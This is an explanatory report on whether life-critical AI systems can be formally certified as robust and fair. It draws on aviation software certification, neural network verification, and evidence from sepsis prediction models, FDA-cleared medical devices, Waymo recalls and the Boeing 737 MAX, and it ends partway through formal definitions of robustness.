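# Safety certification of life-critical AI: can robustness and fairness be formally certified?

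## What certification means and why neural networks do not fit it

In safety certification, an authority or another independent body examines evidence about a product and formally finds that it meets stated requirements. Aircraft and many medical devices go through some version of this before the public relies on them. Machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from example data instead of hand-written rules, now look for tumours in scans, pick out pedestrians ahead of a car and advise pilots, all tasks in which a mistake can kill. Some researchers want authorities to certify two properties of such systems by mathematical proof. Robustness means, roughly, that a small change in the input does not change the decision. Fairness means, roughly, that a person's sex, age or ethnicity does not improperly change it. Aviation is a good place to see what this would involve, because its authorities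 have approved safety-critical software under written guidelines since 1982.

The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines an attestation as a statement, issued after a decision, that specified requirements have been shown to be met. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association, repeats that definition and warns that the statement carries no legal guarantee by itself. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification more narrowly, as attestation by a third party. The standard calls attestation by a product's maker a "declaration", which is developer assurance. The difference matters for AI because providers under the European Union's AI Act largely certify themselves, as Levy and Perl (2026) report from the legal literature in *Bounding the Black Box*.

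Verification checks whether a product meets its requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements are complete and correct. A braking system can pass verification and still be dangerous if its requirements don't cover icy roads.

### How authorities certify flight software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies software only as part of a whole aircraft or engine, because experience has shown that many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between systems that looked separate. The manufacturer's engineers therefore work down from the whole aircraft. They list its functions, such as flight control or fuel management, and ask what would happen if each one stopped, malfunctioned or activated when it shouldn't. The industry guideline ARP4761 covers this safety assessment, and its companion ARP4754 covers developing the aircraft and its systems in response.

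The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts the resulting failure conditions by severity and sets an allowable probability for each class. The class also determines the design assurance level of the software involved, from A to E. The table lists these alongside the number of objectives that applicants had to meet at each level under the 1992 software guideline DO-178B, as counted in Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011).

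| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Allowable probability per flight hour | Objectives (DO-178B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too burdened to cope | about 10⁻⁷ or less | 65 |
| C | Major: significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | 57 |
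| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | 28 |
| E | No effect on safety | no requirement | none |

DO-178C, the current version, raised the counts for the top three levels to 71, 69 and 62, according to Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools.

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when the British authority was preparing to certify Concorde. The authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in system design, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults together. Checking the sum over every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit by a hundred, giving 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The FAA still uses this figure, but meeting it is not enough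 if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable it is.

Exhaustive testing cannot establish 10⁻⁹ for a complex system. According to the FAA, such testing is either impossible, because engineers cannot determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Applicants instead use "development assurance", which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The authority can inspect the results of this work, unlike "developer assurance", a similar term that means the maker's word. The work must be more rigorous when a malfunction could have worse effects.

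DO-178C sets out this work for software. According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, it specifies objectives, activities for meeting them, and evidence that they have been met. Applicants may propose another route, but this is the established one. Its central idea is traceability. Engineers refine each system requirement into software requirements, then a design, then code, and record the links in both directions so that a reviewer can find out why any line of code is there.

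Testing follows the same links. Engineers derive tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the code the tests have run. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that if some code has not run, they can add more requirements-based tests until all of it has. Level A has a stricter criterion, called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose an alarm sounds when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. The tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the alarm sounds. Rushby points out that besides making testing thorough, this rule forces people to write detailed requirements, because requirements-based tests can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. The rule also exposes code that no requirements-based test can reach, which might do something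 unintended.

Even aviation, the model case of third-party certification, relies a good deal on manufacturers. In the United States, much of the day-to-day checking is done by "designated engineering representatives", whom the FAA approves but the manufacturers employ. Rushby concedes that this looks like a conflict of interest, but argues that these representatives know their systems better than outsiders would.

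There is also a puzzle in the scheme. The targets are probabilities, but the objectives in DO-178 concern correctness, and an applicant at a higher level simply meets more of them. Why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower rate of failure? Rushby, building on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, suggests thinking about the chance that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. In simplified form:

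P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect)

Nuclear regulators set the first factor, the probability that the software is imperfect, to 1 and rely on random testing to push the second, the probability that imperfect software fails, below about one in a thousand. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on correctness work to reduce the first factor. Rushby doubts that level A delivers 10⁻⁹. From the incidents on record, he guesses that the failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, and he thinks even that is partly due to flight testing.

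Conventionally certified aviation software still has a good safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that investigators had blamed no passenger crash on software, and Levy and Perl made a similar claim in 2026 about software certified under DO-178. But two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a flight-control function, acting on one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Levy and Perl's claim holds only if one blames these crashes on the function's requirements rather than the code that implemented them. That would fit Rushby's earlier finding that, in less serious incidents, essentially all software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Conventional certification is strong at verifying that code meets its requirements but weak at validating the requirements themselves.

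### What a neural network classifier does

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple function to the results. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) writes layer i as ReLU(Aᵢx + Bᵢ), where x is the incoming list, Aᵢ holds the weights and Bᵢ the biases. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

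The last layer usually omits the ReLU and produces one score for each possible answer. A function called softmax then raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. If "pedestrian" scores 2, "cyclist" 1 and "empty road" 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier answers "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.67. This calculation does not guarantee that answers given with a confidence of 0.67 are right 67% of the time.

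A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them over many passes through labelled examples to reduce the classifier's errors. Large networks have millions or billions of weights. After training, the developer can freeze the weights, which makes the classifier a fixed function from pictures to answers.

### Where networks break the scheme

The first difficulty is writing the requirements. Nobody knows how to define a picture of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so engineers use a network. They can require the classifier to find pedestrians and set an accuracy target, but they cannot refine this into the detailed requirements a programmer would work from. The training data conveys the intended behaviour. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, from three aerospace companies,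 say that this behaviour emerges implicitly from training instead of from "shall" statements.

Traceability also fails, because no single weight in a neural network serves a particular requirement that a reviewer could find. Each weight has its value because that value reduced errors in combination with all the other weights. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier study of design assurance for neural networks, according to which the link from requirements to implementation has become "statistical rather than deterministic".

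A neural network classifier with frozen weights gives the same answer each time it is run on the same picture, because the arithmetic is the same. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* treats the output of such systems as non-deterministic by design, so that repeating a test proves nothing. Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, which is a better description of a classifier with frozen weights. But an engineer still has no reason to trust the answer on the next picture, which may differ from a tested one by an amount no person would notice.

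Finally, coverage testing is meaningless for neural networks. Conventional code is full of branches, and a test that takes one branch does not run the others. In a network, every input goes through every multiplication. As Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage. An engineer could feed the pedestrian classifier one photograph of an empty road and report full coverage. The coverage rule then serves none of the purposes that Rushby found in it. The testing is not thorough, nobody has had to write detailed requirements, and unreached code cannot reveal unintended behaviour, because that behaviour lies in the same weights as the intended behaviour.

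Aviation's approach depends on a believable chance that the software is perfect. A classifier that mislabels two test pictures in a hundred is certainly imperfect, at least as a classifier. The first factor in Rushby's formula, the probability that the software is imperfect, is therefore 1, and the result depends entirely on the second factor, the failure rate. Engineers then need either strong evidence that this rate is very small or a surrounding design that keeps the network's mistakes from doing harm.

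The industry standards body SAE International reviewed the existing guidelines in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and concluded, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that engineers have shown machine learning can pass through conventional processes up to level C in selected cases, including a classifier of runway signs. The standard methods are not sufficient for levels A and B, where a failure can kill.

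### What a formal certificate consists of

In formal verification, a program tries to prove that a statement holds for all inputs, rather than testing a sample of them. It may instead find a counterexample, which is an input that makes the statement false. Aviation already accepts formal proofs for ordinary code. A supplement to DO-178C lets applicants claim credit for them if the proof method never misses an error, though it may raise false alarms. *Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, describes two companies that replaced some of their testing with formal verification and found it cost-effective.

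A formal certificate for a neural network would have four parts: a specification, a mathematical model of the system, a proof that the model meets the specification, and an argument that meeting the specification makes the system safe in use.

The specification names a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, it might require that the network never advise a left turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* gives the general form, in which the output N(x) must satisfy a logical property for every input x in a chosen region. This differs from a test because it covers every input in the region.

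A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical model, which differs slightly from the system that flies. For example, a proof may treat the weights as exact real numbers, whereas a flight computer rounds them. Bezzecchi and colleagues also warn of small discrepancies between the powerful machines used to train a network and the limited hardware that runs it on board. The mathematical model may also have to include the system's surroundings. Wing (2021), a computer scientist at Columbia University, starts with the traditional task of showing that a model M satisfies a property P. For a self-driving car, she adds the environment E, meaning the traffic, roads and pedestrians. For a learned model alone, she adds the data D, including assumptions about unseen data. If those assumptions are false, the proof is still logically valid but no longer applies to the model in use.

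To prove that a network meets its specification, a verifier can translate the network into a system of constraints. Each ReLU becomes two variables, its input and its output, with a rule connecting them. The verifier then searches for values that obey all the rules but violate the specification. If it shows that none exist, the specification holds. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft by extending the simplex method, a classic procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Its verifier proved properties of networks ten times larger than any that existing methods had handled.

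No program can check the last part, the argument that the specification captures safety. In Wing's example, a vision system that looks for cars on the road should give the same answer when a car has a dent in its side, but one that inspects cars at the end of a production line should not. Both systems could use the same network and proof technique, yet a theorem that dents don't change the answer would be reassuring for the first and alarming for the second. People have to make this argument, and they can make it badly. Rushby recalls that an independent review of a 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found the aircraft's written safety case worthless.

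In Rushby's formula, a proof can bring the chance of imperfection back close to zero, but only for the property in the specification. Formal certification is therefore feasible only if someone can write the desired property down exactly enough for a machine to check, a verifier can prove it for a network large enough to be useful, and the proof bears on whether people come to harm. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the others. For example, the requirement that changing each pixel by a tiny amount must not change the label is easy to write down, and a verifier may be able to prove it for a small network, but the proof would not cover the graffiti on a stop sign that Wing cites as having fooled a classifier. For fairness, even the first condition is disputed, because there are several reasonable definitions and some of them contradict each other.

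Wing is hopeful, partly because formal methods went from early successes with hardware protocols and device drivers to regular use at companies such as Intel, Microsoft and Amazon. She sees no reason why AI should not benefit from the same scrutiny. But she acknowledges that some properties people want, such as transparency, may be impossible to formalize, and verification can cover only what someone has formalized. When she wrote, scaling the techniques to industrial systems was still a challenge.

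Levy and Perl consider that challenge close to fatal. They argue that exact proof becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons and requires full access to the weights, which the owners of commercial models rarely give. The objection about access is weaker for aircraft than for a purchased chatbot, because an authority that can refuse a certificate can also demand to see the weights, much as it can now ask for source code. The objection about size applies even when the owner cooperates. Levy and Perl instead propose having an authority set an acceptable probability of failure, then using random samples to estimate an upper bound on how often the system fails.

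## Evidence from deployed systems where developers' assurances were accepted

Formal certification is laborious, and it would be unnecessary if developers' statements about their systems were reliable. Hospitals, road authorities and aviation regulators have all relied on such statements to some degree, so there is now a record of how accurate they were. Almost all of this evidence is observational. Nobody has run an experiment that assigned some systems to independent certification, accepted others on the developer's word, and compared the number of injuries.

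### Predicting sepsis in hospitals

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic patient records company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a regression model, essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient, and much simpler than a neural network. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

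In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 cases from their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled this result with two later studies, covering 922,754 patients at eleven sites. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and none of the eleven sites reached the bottom of Epic's range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports more varied results elsewhere, from 0.47 to 0.83. One suspected cause of the shortfall is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics already suspect an infection, so the model's output partly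 repeated what they knew.

Patel and colleagues made the same comparison for Epic's other models.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

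Epic's figure for the deterioration model was accurate, but a hospital could not have distinguished it from the others without testing the models itself.

Epic replaced the sepsis model in 2022 with a more complex one that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures held up. Those figures still omitted much that a hospital would need to know. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37, and between 74% and 87% of patients flagged at these settings did not have sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count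 is available. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at one site and 30% at another.

The result also depends on how sepsis is defined and which patients are included, so a developer could truthfully advertise several different figures for the same model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new model silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored it against three official definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 under a definition that gave 5,832 cases, 0.85 under one that gave 3,881, and 0.94 under the strictest, which gave 2,366. Even the 0.89 is inflated, because two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were easy to tell from septic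 patients. Under the same definition, the AUROC fell to 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department.

### Medical devices with clearance but little published evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to the commentary *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Nearly all went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This counts as certification, but a maker can often show equivalence without a prospective test on patients, so the claim that the device works in the clinic may still rest on the maker's word.

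*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Six mentioned a randomised trial and three gave outcomes for patients, such as survival. Only 31 (4.5%) described the demographics of the people studied, and 60 (8.7%) gave separate results for groups such as women or older patients. The share giving separate results rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones, but the share reporting a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, among 168 devices authorised in 2024, 43.5% of summaries reported patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity. Makers may have shown the FDA more evidence than it published, a limitation that *Generalizability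 of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* acknowledges, but a hospital choosing a product can't see that unpublished evidence.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database and found recalls for 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for the type of company, year and specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

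A later analysis by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, weakens this finding. They followed 903 devices and found recalls for 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But products that combine software with hardware were recalled far more often than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%). After adjusting for this and other differences, they estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% risk with one. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the gap between them, so the link between missing clinical evidence and recalls is plausible but not established.

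Lin and colleagues list 113 recalls, three-quarters of them for software problems. One product could bring up another patient's images when a doctor compared scans. Another could flip images, which might lead to a misdiagnosis. The hardware faults included a weak battery and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. A proof that a product's neural network ignores tiny changes to its input would not have caught any of these faults.

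### Gaps between groups of patients

A product's overall accuracy can hide a large gap between groups. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case. If S is the share of ill patients that the product catches and x is a group's share of the patients, its sensitivity within that group could be as low as

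1 − (1 − S) / x

One widely studied chest X-ray product detected an average of 84% of ill patients, and women made up 47% of patients. If every missed case were a woman, the product would catch only 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%, of ill women. It could miss every case in a group that makes up 14% of patients and still average 84%. These are hypothetical worst cases, and only separate results for each group can show whether the product performs worse for any of them. Of 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products, only 77 reported both the size of at least one demographic group and the results for it, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity.

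Researchers have found gaps between patient groups in some of the systems they studied but not in others. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers a mammography product used on women who had already had breast surgery or a biopsy. Among women without cancer in the biopsy group, the false alarm rate, calculated from the published counts, was 6.1% for White women and 9.8% for all others. A false alarm can lead to more tests and weeks of worry. The women with false alarms were also about four years older on average, so race may not be the cause. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, which tested a research model, race no longer predicted false alarms once the analysis accounted for other characteristics. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening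 Mammography Cases* reports no significant difference by race, age or breast density, but it covers only 202 patients, too few to rule out a gap as large as the one in the biopsy group.

For chest X-rays, most of the evidence comes from research models rather than commercial products. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes an experiment in which Glocker and colleagues applied a single decision threshold to all patients. Performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a newer type of model wrongly classified ill patients as healthy at rates that differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) found that taking demographic groups into account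 when choosing thresholds reduced the number of missed rare diseases, but many were still missed. It recommends the method for measuring unfairness, not as a cure for it.

The new sepsis model did better. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the groups' different rates of sepsis would explain. At Mass General Brigham the AUROC was higher for Black patients than for White patients (0.92 against 0.88), but this probably doesn't mean the model favours Black patients. Sepsis was rarer among them, and the model generally ranks patients better in groups where sepsis is rare. The wider literature doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the average gap between groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 studies, but some of them don't measure an algorithm's accuracy,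 and one is about waiting times in children's emergency departments.

Triage systems decide who gets care first, so their flaws can be dangerous. *AI Triage in Primary Care* cites the best-known case, an algorithm that used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the algorithm systematically underestimated their needs. Because the algorithm did not use race as an input, a verifier could have immediately proved that changing a patient's race would not change the score.

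Consumer chatbots now give triage advice as well. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 52% of emergencies, the system's advice was not urgent enough. For example, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see someone within a day or two. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, although the study could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. In borderline cases, a remark by friends or family playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by about 12, mostly towards less urgent care. A doctor might give such a remark some weight, but this is close to the kind of fragility that a robustness requirement should forbid. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and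 test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three general chatbots gave insufficiently urgent advice in 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk respiratory cases. These cases differed from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the comparison is rough.

### Robotaxis under self-certification

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes later, by investigating defects and pressing for recalls. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update.

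In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, issued a recall because its cars could slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive past it. Waymo said it had finished updating every affected vehicle in November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, and said most of the incidents had happened after the fix (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March.

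Waymo had similar problems with construction zones. It recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June after several drove past ramp closures into work sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November California barred Waymo from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department said that three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame and called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over intersections where people direct traffic (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls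 On The Same Day*). Waymo said that it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. In 2025 its researchers reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The study was the company's own and the human figure is an estimate, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The study is weaker evidence about deaths, since there is only about one per 80 million miles on American roads. It also doesn't contradict the school bus incidents, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous in a rare situation, such as when children are crossing in front of a bus.

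### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 show how aviation's reliance on manufacturers can fail. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which changed its handling when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The FAA delegated much of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing's own employees.

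During development, Boeing raised the amount MCAS could move the tail each time it activated from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and it could activate repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within seconds, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic, and the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe did not apply. In both crashes, false sensor readings triggered MCAS and the crews could not regain control, killing 346 people in total. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that it had deceived FAA staff about how MCAS worked.

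MCAS was conventional software, without machine learning, and it did what its requirements specified. In simplified form, it had to push the nose down whenever the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle was above a limit. A verifier could have proved that the software met this requirement for every possible input, including false sensor readings. The proof would therefore have guaranteed that the software would push the nose down when a broken sensor gave a reading above the limit and the other two conditions were met.

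If the specification had required that one faulty sensor never cause repeated nose-down commands, a verifier would have found a counterexample much like the two flights. Boeing's redesign, which compares both sensors and acts only once per event, comes close to satisfying this requirement. But someone had to think of the requirement first, and an engineer who had would hardly have needed a verifier to see the danger. The MAX lacked an independent reviewer with full information who questioned the assumptions about pilots and sensors.

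### Independent checks and formal proofs

Most of these cases support testing by someone other than the developer, in the setting where people will use the system. That is a more modest requirement than formal certification, which the cases are often used to argue for. Without any formal proof, Michigan's researchers exposed the first sepsis model's flaws by running it on their own patients, and schools gave NHTSA a reason to doubt Waymo's fix by recording its violations.

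It is hard to see how a theorem could replace such checks in medicine, because failures often come from a mismatch between a system and its patients. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* shows this with three products. When researchers set the alert threshold using only women aged 40 to 49 and then applied it to the full range of ages, false alarms rose by 130%, 201% and 232%. The networks had not changed, so any proof about their weights would have remained valid despite the extra false alarms.

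Formal proof is more promising for the school bus incidents. The cars often slowed or stopped first, which suggests that their software had detected something and then responded wrongly. If so, it is easy to specify that a car must not move off while its software registers a stopped school bus, and a verifier might be able to check the planning software against that rule. NHTSA has not yet determined the cause, and this proof would not help if the software stopped detecting the flashing lights. Correct responses to police hand signals would be harder still to prove, because a raised palm is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian.

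The record is also biased toward common failures, because outsiders can catch a failure by observation only if it happens often enough to count. Sepsis affects a few patients in every hundred, so a large hospital can test a warning system in months. No hospital or airline could observe enough hours of operation to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The argument for proof is therefore strongest for rare failures, where field studies provide the least evidence.

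### Objections to independent certification

Developers and some doctors object that independent certification would itself do harm, and they are partly right. Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, and the validation across four health systems appeared in February 2026. The new model beat the old one on every measure at every site. If those hospitals had waited for the study, their patients would have spent more than three extra years with a worse warning system. Local checks are quicker. Mass General Brigham collected its data in under six months, while the model ran in the background without alerting doctors.

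Withholding a useful system can also lead to deaths. For the septic patients it caught, the new model warned a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Multiplying these figures would exaggerate the benefit, because doctors must first notice the true alert among all the false ones. Wong and colleagues also did not measure whether fewer patients died. The possible loss is still real. If Waymo's comparison is even roughly right, the loss is larger for robotaxis, and keeping them off the road until someone had proved them safe would lead to more injuries in the meantime.

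Walston and colleagues calculate that checking a tuberculosis detector separately for men and women takes at least 2,798 patients if one in ten has the disease. Checking it for small ethnic groups would take far larger studies, which a rural hospital could never run alone. Hospitals that build models for their own use face a similar problem. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The size of these studies is a good reason for hospitals to share the work or for a regulator to organise it, but a weaker reason to trust the developer, whose own test may also have included too few patients from small ethnic groups.

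The strongest objection to formal certificates in particular is that they can give false reassurance. The 737 MAX was certified, and so was every AI device in the recall studies. A certificate may lead people to stop checking for problems, especially if they don't know what it covers, and the phrase "mathematically proved" could make this worse. A doctor who hears that a scanner's software is "proved robust" may reasonably think it seldom misses tumours, when the proof shows only that slight changes to the pixels won't change its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

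## Writing robustness and fairness as properties a machine can check

How much a proof of robustness means for a patient depends on the exact property proved. Ideally, that property would be correctness, meaning that the model calls a patient urgent if and only if the patient needs urgent care. But urgent need is hard to define exactly, just as a pedestrian is hard to define in pixels, a difficulty that *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) also notes. Researchers have therefore turned to weaker properties, which compare the model's answers with one another rather than with the right answer. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a verification toolkit, notes that research has concentrated on local robustness, which is well defined even when nobody can specify what the model should do.

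Consider an invented triage model that takes a patient's age, sex, heart rate and blood oxygen level and answers "urgent" or "can wait". It computes a score

s = 0.1 × (heart rate − 110) + 0.5 × (94 − oxygen) + 0.02 × (age − 50), plus 0.4 if the patient is male

and answers "urgent" when s is above zero. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e^−|s|), which is what softmax gives for two classes. The confidence is 0.5 when s is zero and approaches 1 as s moves away from zero in either direction. A neural network would have thousands or millions of weights in place of these four, but the same definitions apply to it.

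### Robustness

Local robustness at an input x means that every input within the perturbation radius ε of x gets the same answer:

for every x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Here f is the model and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. For images, verifiers usually measure distance as the largest change in any pixel. A patient's attributes have different units, so *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) gives each attribute its own tolerance. Suppose a hospital allows for errors of 5 beats per minute in heart rate and 2 percentage points in oxygen, and none in age or sex.

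A 50-year-old woman with a heart rate of 130 and 94% oxygen scores 2. The worst permitted errors lower her score by 0.1 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The model is locally robust at this input because the score stays above zero. With a heart rate of 112, her score would be only 0.2, and a reading three beats lower would change the answer from "urgent" to "can wait".

Local robustness gives no guarantee about patients nobody has checked, and a certificate has to cover patients who have not arrived yet. Global robustness makes the same requirement for every pair of inputs:

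for all x, x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

No useful classifier satisfies this, because only a model that gives every patient the same answer can. If we gradually change the readings of a patient the model calls urgent into those of one who can wait, the answer flips at some point. Readings on either side of the flip can be arbitrarily close, so they form a counterexample for any ε above zero. In the triage model, 50-year-old women with 94% oxygen and heart rates of 110 and 110.1 are such a pair. Rounding doesn't help much. If the monitor reports whole beats, no two different heart rates are within half a beat of each other, so a tolerance that small tests nothing about heart rate, while a tolerance of one beat allows a counterexample again.

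Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, repair the definition by requiring agreement only where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold κ (kappa):

for all x, x′: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every attribute i, and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

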